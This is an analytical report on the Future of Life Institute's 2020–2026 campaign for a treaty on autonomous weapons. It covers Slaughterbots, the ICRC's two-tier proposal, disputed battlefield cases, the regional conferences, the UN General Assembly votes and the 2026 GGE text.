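# The Future of Life Institute's campaign on autonomous weapons, 2020–2025

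## What did FLI ask for after Slaughterbots, and who ran the campaign?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). It makes grants, runs public campaigns, and lobbies governments in the United States and the European Union and at the United Nations. One of its longest-running causes is a treaty on autonomous weapons.

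An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without a human choosing each one. The operator of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, watches a video feed and decides what to strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps to develop the laws of war, says autonomous weapons work from a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to that profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

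States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. States decide by consensus both in the group and at the convention's own meetings, so any participating state can block a proposal.

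FLI became widely known for its work on autonomous weapons through *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes that it funded in 2017. In the film, a chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone with face recognition and an explosive charge. The drone attacks a mannequin, and worse attacks follow. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, instigated the film. He told Lucien Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers had failed to make officials understand the danger, and that one senior US defence official had assured them there was no risk of a Skynet. Russell was worried about the number of weapons, because an army that no longer needs a pilot for each drone can launch as many as it can buy. Critics called the scenario unrealistic and technically unfeasible. Russell answered that engineers already knew how to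 build every part, that such a weapon would be good enough if it worked half the time, and that a wartime crash programme could produce it in under two years. He knew of no effective defence against a large swarm, but conceded that some of the relevant work was classified.

### From a total ban to two tiers

By June 2020 FLI had set out its policy in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Taylor Jones, 2020), which called for a legally binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons outright and include a critical mass of the leading AI countries. It argued that small autonomous drones would be cheap enough for terrorists, and that their makers could program them to hunt people by age, sex or ethnicity. FLI also saw the treaty as an early test of whether states can restrain an AI race at all, and doubted that governments that failed it would manage to restrain a race towards artificial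 general intelligence.

FLI's proposed ban covered only systems that identify, select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that a person must understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force. The ban excluded missile defence because its target is a missile. FLI acknowledged that the treaty might never come. It expected "incremental progress at best" from the CCW and listed lesser measures that might help in the meantime, such as political declarations, national rules on human control and agreements in other forums.

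The ICRC made a more workable demand on 12 May 2021. It recommended that states prohibit both autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also proposed requiring human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. Diplomats call banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest the two-tier approach. Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, welcomed this structure as much as the call for new law.

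Once its crew switches it on, a gun that defends a base against incoming missiles may track targets by radar and fire without anyone approving the shot. Such a gun is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but neither prohibition would apply to it, because it shoots at objects and behaves predictably. It would stay in service under rules on where it operates and who supervises it. FLI's 2020 definition would have left it out of the treaty altogether. Both the "total ban" and the two-tier approach would therefore allow such a gun.

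A munition that circles over an area and dives on armoured vehicles is a harder case. Its target profile describes an object, so on a plain reading the ban on targeting people does not apply, even though a crew sits inside. The same hardware may pass or fail depending on the limits on its use. It could well pass if it searches only for tanks, over a few square kilometres of empty front line, for twenty minutes. If it roams for hours over a district full of buses and farm machinery, it fails on area, duration and the presence of civilians. If its user cannot foresee what the recognition software will mistake for a tank, the ban on unpredictable weapons also applies.

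The ICRC would prohibit a small drone that picks out people by facial recognition, however accurate the software. Even a commander who loads one enemy officer's photograph, and so has arguably chosen the target, does not know when or where the drone will strike, or whom it will identify as the officer.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the ICRC's ideas, the argument would move to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable". The vehicle-hunting munition supports that prediction. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, raised a more basic objection in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Nasu argued that existing law already forbids weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and that commanders can meet their duties by restricting where a weapon operates.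 Nasu also asked why a drone that selects lawful targets accurately should count as less humane than long-range artillery that kills many people at once. The ICRC's objection to targeting people is not only about accuracy, because the ICRC also holds that sensors and software should not replace human decisions about life and death. Someone who rejects that premise will not find the prohibition persuasive.

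In November 2021, FLI endorsed the ICRC's two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and limits the use of others, and it has kept to that approach since. FLI had called for an outright ban in 2020, but the idea of a narrower treaty was not new in its circle. Russell had suggested in 2017 that a treaty might cover only anti-personnel weapons. The bans that FLI and the ICRC propose still differ slightly. FLI's current page, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls for bans on weapons that target humans, weapons that are highly unpredictable and weapons that function beyond meaningful human control. The third category is FLI's addition. When the ICRC (2026) restated its position in March 2026, it still asked for two prohibitions and for limits on the use of other weapons.

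### The sequel

FLI then presented its new demand in a film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, whose title imitates a computer instruction to kill humans. *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), FLI's announcement of the film's release on 30 November 2021, describes a world where autonomous weapons have already spread. Armies use them, and so does any group that wants to attack a particular person or population on a large scale. The film also presents a solution that FLI took from the ICRC, a treaty that includes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

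FLI timed the film's release for the Geneva talks. The GGE met at the beginning of December and ended without any consensus, and the CCW's Sixth Review Conference later that month also failed to open treaty negotiations. Will Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, reported that over 10 million people had watched the film on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter within three weeks of its release. This is FLI's own figure, and adding up views across platforms can count the same person more than once. FLI thought the size of the audience put the film in a good position to influence the delegates, but the outcome in Geneva shows no sign of that influence.

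### Had the weapons reached the battlefield?

To support its call for urgency, FLI wrote in November 2021 that slaughterbots "have been used on the battlefield". Seventeen months earlier, its position paper had said that, to FLI's knowledge, every system then in use in drone warfare kept a human in the loop. FLI named no incident when it announced the film, but the case that had made headlines between the two statements was in Libya.

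In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that the UN-backed government's forces had routed those of commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

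The panel's findings support the conclusions that Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the arms embargo and that the panel believed they could attack without a data link. They do not show that a Kargu-2 chose and killed anyone. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike, and it leaves open whether an operator was in control. Its grammar suggests that the "significant casualties" the panel mentioned were losses of Pantsir air-defence systems, although James Vincent of The Verge, in an article that Petra Rešlová reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took them for losses among Haftar's troops.

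Specialists quickly objected. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the weapon had caused any casualties, and that Jack McDonald of King's College London could not tell from the report whether it had flown autonomously or manually. According to the EurAsian Times, the chief executive of STM, the drone's maker, said that an operator presses a button before any attack. STM is not a neutral source, and its own marketing had advertised machine-learning software that could engage a vehicle or a person. The drone-swarm researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought that the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use, but he also noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or a program is flying it, which is a problem for all such evidence.

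Whether FLI's claim was accurate also depends on the definition. FLI defined slaughterbots as weapons that identify, select and kill people, and the Libyan evidence was too weak to support a flat statement about those. The claim would have been true and unremarkable if FLI had meant weapons like Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1980s that stays over an area for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, and in August 2021 the ICRC told the GGE that militaries already used such weapons, mostly against certain military objects and under close supervision.

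Better evidence came in June 2026, when Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off field test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, with orders to attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent to inspect the result found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). If the account is accurate, these were slaughterbots in FLI's sense. But it relies on Kokhanovskyi's word, and his company makes drones. ntv, in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), presented it as a manufacturer's claim.

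The stronger case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised what Ukrainian investigators had told The New York Times. The Molniya drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. The investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. One held unencrypted terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe that an operator sets the general destination and the drone picks the final target, such as a propane tank. Until then, both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. Brendan Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous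 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

The missing antennas rule out a live pilot, but a drone on a fixed course needs no antenna either, so the evidence for autonomous targeting is mainly the code. The investigators belong to one side in the war, and the reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. That drone missed and hit a wall, and its remains killed them, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). If the investigators are right, the software was looking for objects, so the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people might not have covered it. The ICRC's proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would have, because it wants no such weapon to operate in places like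 a city petrol station.

FLI's 2021 claim therefore went further than the evidence then supported, though later events have come much closer to matching it. On its current page, FLI states that autonomous weapons "have now been used on the battlefield", but further down it says more cautiously that reports of their use "are starting to mount up".

### The people behind the campaign

Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist, led FLI's work on autonomous weapons in 2021. That March, she and Anna Yelizarova relaunched the educational website autonomousweapons.org, according to the *FLI March 2021 Newsletter* (2021). In December, Javorsky presented the sequel on BBC programmes. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also spoke for the campaign. Russell was an ally but not on FLI's staff.

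FLI gave its diplomatic work to a new Director of European Policy, a post it advertised in March 2021. The director would lead FLI's European advocacy on autonomous weapons and AI. Mark Brakel held the job by December, when he attended the Review Conference in Geneva for FLI.

Anna Hehir was working on autonomous weapons for FLI by February 2023. Hehir had previously spent six years as a policy officer at the Australian embassy in France and had also worked at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva. FLI's staff page, *Anna Hehir*, gives the title Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems, while Tech Policy Press's biography, also titled *Anna Hehir*, gives Head of Military AI Governance. The second title is broader and probably later, but neither biography is dated. Javorsky remained publicly active after Hehir arrived and sat on a panel at the 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous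 weapons.

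## Why did the campaign look beyond Geneva, and what did the regional conferences agree?

### How the Geneva talks stalled

France's ambassador proposed in 2013 that CCW states discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met in May 2014. States set up the GGE in 2016. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. Other states refused. In 2019 all the states accepted eleven guiding principles. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) explained that states meant these only to guide their own deliberations, so the principles banned nothing. Human Rights Watch takes a side in the dispute, having co-founded Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

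At the end of 2019, states scheduled four weeks of meetings over the next two years on "a normative and operational framework", a phrase that could cover anything from a treaty to a code of conduct. They promised to aim for results by the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Covid-19 forced them to postpone the 2020 meetings, and the Review Conference ended with no agreement on binding rules.

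FLI misdated that conference to December 2022 in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), its handbook for officials. The wrong date makes the regional meetings look like an immediate response to the failure in Geneva, but the first of them took place fourteen months later. The idea of meeting elsewhere also predated the failure. Brazil had held a symposium in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020, and Austria was by then planning a conference in Vienna for early 2021.

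Just before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) identified India, Russia and the United States as the most prominent opponents of a new treaty. All three argued that the existing law of war was sufficient. Russia and the United States had also called negotiations "premature" in 2019. India agreed and said it did not want to widen the "technology gap" between states, presumably because new rules could favour countries that already had the technology. Some governments gave military reasons. Israel saw "operational advantages" in autonomous weapons, and Australia argued the technology could help avoid civilian casualties. China's position is harder to classify because in 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them.

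Accounts differ on who blocked negotiations. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, mainly blamed Russia for stopping proposals to negotiate from 2021 onwards. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, named the United States alongside Russia. Both accounts may be right, since one objection is enough under the consensus rule and a second opponent can let the first take the blame.

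### The argument over forums

In the diplomats' guide, FLI argued against relying on the CCW. It counted 66 countries outside the convention by subtracting the CCW's 127 parties from the UN's 193 members. The true number is slightly higher, because the Holy See and Palestine are parties to the CCW but not UN members. FLI also objected to the consensus rule and pointed out that the CCW had produced no new international law for twenty years. Finally, it objected that the CCW deals with the conduct of war, which leaves out much of what worries FLI, including human rights abuses and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. For instance, a police force that sends an armed drone after a suspect is not fighting a war, so a CCW protocol would be poorly suited to regulating it.

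Campaigners had two models for working outside Geneva. Like-minded states had gone outside the UN to negotiate the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, while the treaty banning nuclear weapons began with a vote in the General Assembly. Docherty and Wareham wrote that states using such methods had agreed strong treaties in 15 months or less.

These precedents also support the case for staying in the CCW. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three treaties, and the talks went quickly partly because the strongest objectors stayed away. All three countries are parties to the CCW, as are India and Israel, so a protocol agreed there would have the consent of the states that build the most advanced weapons. Russia, India and several members of NATO wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. At the Vienna conference in 2024, according to Klare, Canada, Italy,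 Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States called the CCW the most appropriate forum, as did Australia and Japan.

FLI replied in its *Autonomous Weapons Newsletter* in May 2024. Maggie Munro and Anna Hehir reported that some governments in Vienna had dismissed General Assembly negotiations as an unhelpful "parallel process", and as less inclusive than the CCW. They answered that supporters of this view were promoting a parallel political declaration of their own, and that a body of 193 members can hardly be less inclusive than one of 127. The first answer is fair. The second addresses who may attend, but the objection makes most sense as a worry about who would sign, since negotiations open to every country could still produce a treaty that no major military power joins.

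FLI addressed that worry better in its guide, where it argued that a treaty can influence states that stay outside it. It cited the limits that the United States, Russia and China had placed on anti-personnel mines without joining the mine ban. Russia is a poor example, because its forces have laid such mines across Ukraine since 2022. FLI's stronger argument is that autonomous drones may soon be cheap enough for any government or armed group to buy, so a treaty among neighbouring states could slow their spread within a region even if no great power signed it.

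The consensus rule is also less of an obstacle than the guide suggests. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained that a majority of CCW parties, at least 65, can have a negotiating conference convened, and that states outside the convention could take part. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations by that September. A majority can therefore start negotiations even if a few states object, but it cannot make those states accept the result.

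FLI counted 119 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in 2024, but according to its notes, several of them looked to the CCW in Geneva to produce one. The Philippines had called in 2021 for negotiations within the CCW, the Dutch government mentioned a CCW protocol as one possible route, and Belgium promised to keep working there for a consensus. Turkey is on both FLI's list of supporters and Klare's list of states that preferred the CCW.

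### Costa Rica and The Hague

Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the first regional conference on autonomous weapons in San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. Nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean sent representatives. Thirteen countries from outside the region, including Russia and the United States, attended as observers. In the resulting Belén Communiqué, the region's states agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument". They wanted it to contain both "prohibitions and regulations", the two-tier approach, and based their case on human rights law and the UN Charter as well as the law of war.

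It is not quite certain how many states adopted the communiqué. New Zealand campaigners, in Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), credited it to 33 states but listed only 29 from the region as taking part. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent countries, and the list omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Docherty and Wareham wrote more cautiously that "over 30" states had adopted the communiqué.

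A communiqué of this kind is a political promise. It needs no ratification, and a government that later ignores it breaks no law. The Belén states promised only to work for negotiations. They set no date or place for the talks and accepted no limits on their own weapons in the meantime. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, the British disarmament group Article 36 conceded that there was no roadmap but saw two gains: other regions could copy the text, and Caribbean states outside the CCW had joined the discussion.

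Max Tegmark made a statement for FLI at the conference in Costa Rica. FLI's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) described the meeting as part of an effort to build support for a treaty while "gradually sidelining the UN forum in Geneva". The governments had been more careful, saying they wanted to address the issue in the CCW and in "other multilateral fora". A state could sign this wording whether it hoped to rescue the Geneva talks or to replace them. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were among those that welcomed action in other forums, such as the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council.

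A week earlier, the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It dealt with military AI in general and ended in a non-binding "call to action", which 57 countries endorsed, according to a Dutch government list. In it, governments warned against adopting AI without enough testing, but also warned that adopting it too slowly could bring "a military disadvantage". On the same day, the United States proposed a political declaration, a set of voluntary guidelines for using AI responsibly in defence. Neither text bans any type of autonomous weapon or commits governments to negotiating new law.

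Stop Killer Robots called both proposals "vague and incoherent". Austria, which wanted a treaty as much as the coalition did, later described the two processes as complementary to its own work. The United States was willing to lead the voluntary approach, which was a clear advantage. In its guide, FLI criticised the lack of restrictions, but it had attended the summit in The Hague, where Mark Brakel and Anna Hehir hosted a panel with Stuart Russell.

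### Luxembourg, Port of Spain and Manila

Three more meetings followed in 2023. At Luxembourg's conference in April, international experts stressed the need for meaningful human control. The event was a discussion open to many kinds of participant. FLI's guide comparing the meetings' declarations includes none from Luxembourg.

In September, members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of fifteen states, declared their support for the "urgent pursuit of an international legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations. They did so at a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago. Most of them had endorsed similar language in the Belén Communiqué seven months before. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, they also emphasised a regional concern, the danger that autonomous weapons would reach criminals and terrorist groups.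 CARICOM's agency for crime and security organised the conference, with Stop Killer Robots and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International as partners.

Other bodies in the Americas also adopted texts that year. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech by the ICRC's regional director to the Caribbean conference, lists a resolution of the Organization of American States among them. The texts were a sign of wide support, but much of it came from the same governments, so adding up the declarations would overcount the states involved.

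The Philippines hosted a meeting of Indo-Pacific countries in Manila in December. The participants' concerns included the risk that autonomous weapons would escalate existing conflicts. FLI's guide contains no declaration from this meeting either, and no evidence that FLI had a role in Luxembourg, Port of Spain or Manila.

### Freetown

Sierra Leone hosted the next conference in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024, for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). President Bio (2024), in *Keynote Address*, called it "the first African regional gathering" on the subject. Foreign ministers, military officials, diplomats and campaigners attended. Munro and Hehir reported that participants discussed armed groups in the Sahel and recognition software that might make more mistakes about Africans because it was trained mainly on pictures of white soldiers.

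In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), representatives committed to "support the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" with "specific prohibitions and regulations". They also promised to strengthen regional cooperation, work with international organisations and civil society, and back efforts "towards the emergence of a common regional position". Like the Belén text, this was a political commitment with no legal force.

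Munro and Hehir wrote that the conference had reached "a common regional position" in support of a treaty. That is stronger than the last of the four commitments, in which the representatives described a common position as still to come. The communiqué was issued in the name of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" and did not list the countries present, so readers cannot tell whether Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger supported it. Those three governments had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the bloc, and two months earlier Mali and Niger had voted in committee against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

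FLI came closest to an organising role at the Sierra Leone conference. Brakel and Hehir travelled to Freetown, and FLI said in its newsletter *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons* that it was proud "to have supported and attended" the conference. It did not say what kind of support it gave, so the statement does not show that FLI funded the meeting. Article 36's managing director, Richard Moyes, spoke on an expert panel about how a treaty could combine prohibitions and regulations, according to Article 36's account of the conference.

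### Vienna

Austria held the largest of the meetings, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. Austria reported more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states, while Computer Weekly reported more than 900 people from 140 countries. Alexander Schallenberg, Austria's foreign minister, told the conference that this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", meaning that governments had a last chance to set rules before the technology spread.

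Participants broadly agreed that people must keep control over the use of force, but disagreed about which forum should regulate it. Klare found that most states represented in Vienna, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa, wanted to negotiate a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly. The seven countries that preferred the CCW also attended. If Austria had asked all 144 delegations to negotiate a joint declaration, it would probably have had to drop the call for a treaty or give up on unanimity.

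Austria instead issued a chair's summary, which the host writes on its own authority, so no delegation could veto it. States could endorse it afterwards. The Austrian Foreign Ministry (2024) had announced in the programme that Austria would issue the summary and send it to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting views for a report to the General Assembly. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems – Current International Discussions* that Austria hoped the conference and the report would create new momentum.

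In the main sentence of its summary, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024), Austria affirmed "our strong commitment" to work urgently with everyone concerned "for an international legal instrument" on autonomous weapons. Austria also reported a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach. The sentence committed only Austria and any state that chose to associate itself with it, though "our" might suggest that it committed all 144 states. Even for them, the commitment was only political. The summary had less formal backing than the Belén and Freetown texts, which governments in those regions had adopted together.

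Article 36's *Vienna Conference* explained that states could associate themselves with the summary's "key points" after the conference. It is unclear how many did. Article 36, Human Rights Watch and Klare all wrote within weeks of the event and gave no number, and neither did Austria in its submission to the Secretary-General. The figure of 144 is for attendance and includes countries that argued against moving the talks, so it cannot be used as the number of endorsements.

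FLI was more visible in Vienna than at the earlier meetings. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, gave a keynote and joined a panel. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists him as a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the organisers did not present him as FLI's representative. Tallinn emphasised the ethical problem of weapons that target people, which Austria's summary described as "the most pressing ethical issue". This is weak evidence that his speech influenced the summary, because the ICRC had been making the same point since 2021 and its president also spoke in Vienna.

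Emilia Javorsky and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, also took part in panels. Aguirre called the CCW "a dead end because of the rule of consensus" and said that states should negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly. In a statement that the Government of the Netherlands published, the GGE's chair, a Dutch diplomat, told the conference that the regional meetings had been "of immense value" to the discussion.

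Austria's foreign ministry ran the conference. Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the Dutch peace organisation PAX partnered with the Austrian government to organise a civil society forum the day before. Article 36 did not name FLI among the organisers of either event.

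## What did the General Assembly resolutions change?

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. A majority can ask the Secretary-General for a report, convene a meeting or open treaty negotiations, as one did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. But a majority cannot oblige any state to give up a weapon, because a resolution on disarmament is a recommendation, and a treaty that grew out of one would bind only the states that joined. States vote on each draft twice, first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and weeks later in the full Assembly, known as the plenary.

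The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the First Committee approved another in October 2026. FLI could lobby for them, but only states can propose drafts and vote. Austria proposed the 2024 text with 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which had hosted regional conferences, joined Austria in sponsoring the 2025 draft.

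### A report, a meeting and a return to Geneva

In resolution 78/241, adopted on 22 December 2023, the Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to gather views on autonomous weapons from states, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. Russia objected, although the request was modest and the sponsors had written that states should tackle the problem "in particular" through the GGE. Its delegate argued that the resolution would undermine the GGE and that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The United States voted in favour but warned that it would not support a "parallel process" to the GGE. Voting yes therefore did not commit a state to negotiating a treaty.

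In his 2024 report, A/79/88, Guterres compiled submissions from both supporters and opponents of a treaty without choosing between them. Japan, for instance, wrote that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without any human involvement, but wanted effective rules that were not legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The Assembly later noted a "broadly shared view" in the submissions that the problem was urgent, though states can agree on that and still disagree about what to do.

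In resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly then decided to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York. All UN members could take part fully, as could observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies. This was a gain for states outside the CCW, which can attend the GGE only as observers. But the sponsors tied the meeting closely to the GGE's work in Geneva. They wanted it to discuss the Secretary-General's report in "full complementarity" with the GGE, and they invited the GGE's chair to brief participants. They also asked the GGE to finish its work by the end of 2025 if it could.

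The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. They had no mandate to negotiate and produced no treaty text, date for negotiations or decision on where to hold them. FLI's role at this stage was to report on the consultations, and Munro and Hehir sent their readers a summary from New York two weeks later.

Campaigners who hoped that the Assembly would take over from the CCW gained little from the next resolution. In 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states thanked the participants in the New York consultations but did not schedule any more. They called on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's draft "with a view to future negotiations". The sponsors dropped a passage from the 2024 text that had stressed the Assembly's own role in peace and security and its nearly universal membership. They also changed their description of Guterres's appeal,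 from calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty to calls to "commence" them.

In 2023, Russia accused the sponsors of trying to take the subject away from Geneva. In 2025, the sponsors were sending it back there, most likely because the GGE was at last making progress on a text, which that year's resolution praised as "a significant milestone".

### Who voted against

The results below give the votes for, against and abstaining. They come from UN records, except for the 2025 committee count, from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the 2026 count, from 日本時事新聞.

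| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Plenary: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Plenary: Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Plenary: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Draft | 163–5–9 | Pending in late November | Committee: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

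Campaigners often quote the figure in the committee column as the Assembly's. Stop Killer Robots reported 156 supporters in its 2025 headline, but 164 states voted for the resolution in the plenary less than four weeks later. Attendance accounts for much of the difference between the two votes. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that 26 states did not vote in the plenary, so that year's drop from 164 votes in committee to 152 in the plenary does not mean that twelve governments changed their minds.

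The United States supported the resolution in 2023 and was not among the states that opposed it or abstained in 2024, but it voted against the 2025 version that December. The wording does not explain the change well, because the 2025 text was closer than earlier versions to what American diplomats had asked for. It left the work in the CCW and did not call for a second meeting in New York. On the same day, the United States also opposed a general resolution on military AI and another demanding human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Washington seems to have turned against UN resolutions on military AI in general.

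India moved in the opposite direction. It opposed the first resolution and, in committee, cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It abstained in 2024 and was on neither list in 2025. China has abstained every year.

### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners also quote the number of states that support a treaty. FLI's figure was 119 in August 2024. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gave "at least 129", and in April 2026 Munro and Hehir cited 130. Organisations that want a treaty compile these tallies by reading national statements and deciding which ones qualify. Their support for a treaty is no reason to dismiss the counts, but governments have not signed up to any such list.

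They also describe the same group of states differently. Human Rights Watch said its 129 states had called for the "urgent negotiation and adoption" of a treaty that both prohibits and regulates. Munro and Hehir wrote only that 130 states support "the concept of an international treaty" in their national positions. The weaker description is safer because Turkey, which was on FLI's list of supporters in 2024, abstained on the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025, even though none of them opened negotiations.

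China is the hardest state to classify, because the ban it called for in 2018 covered only the use of autonomous weapons. A list of states that would accept some binding rule can include China, but it should not be counted, at least without a footnote, among those pressing for the treaty that Human Rights Watch describes, because that makes it look as if a leading military power has joined the campaign.

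Counts of support are lower when the question is narrower. Munro and Hehir reported that in March 2026 more than 70 states wanted to move to negotiations on the basis of the GGE's draft. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour by the middle of the CCW's Review Conference that November. Neither figure shows that support had fallen from 130, since many of the 130 are outside the CCW or may not have spoken. They are better guides to how many governments will argue for a treaty when it matters. The resolutions' 150 or 160 votes are a poor guide because they include states, such as Japan, that have opposed binding rules.

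### The 2026 deadline

In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The GGE had a three-year mandate from the CCW's parties, which ran until 2026 and covered only the "elements" of a possible instrument. Even if everything went well, the group would finish its preparatory work in the year the treaty was due.

The GGE's chair collected the elements in a "rolling text", a draft that he revised during the talks. The group met on it from 2 to 6 March 2026 and adopted a final version on 4 September. It covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, and that can cause death. It excludes attacks in which a person decides both the specific target and the timing. States would have to keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of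 use, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They would also have to guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. Responsibility for an attack could not pass to a machine.

These limits resemble the second half of the ICRC's two-tier approach, but the first half is missing. The ICRC complained that the group had agreed on no specific prohibitions and had largely restated general principles of the law of war. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text, which also had no ban on targeting people. The text covers the drone that carries one enemy officer's photograph, because its commander picks the target but not the moment of attack, but it would allow the drone if the commander observed the limits on its use.

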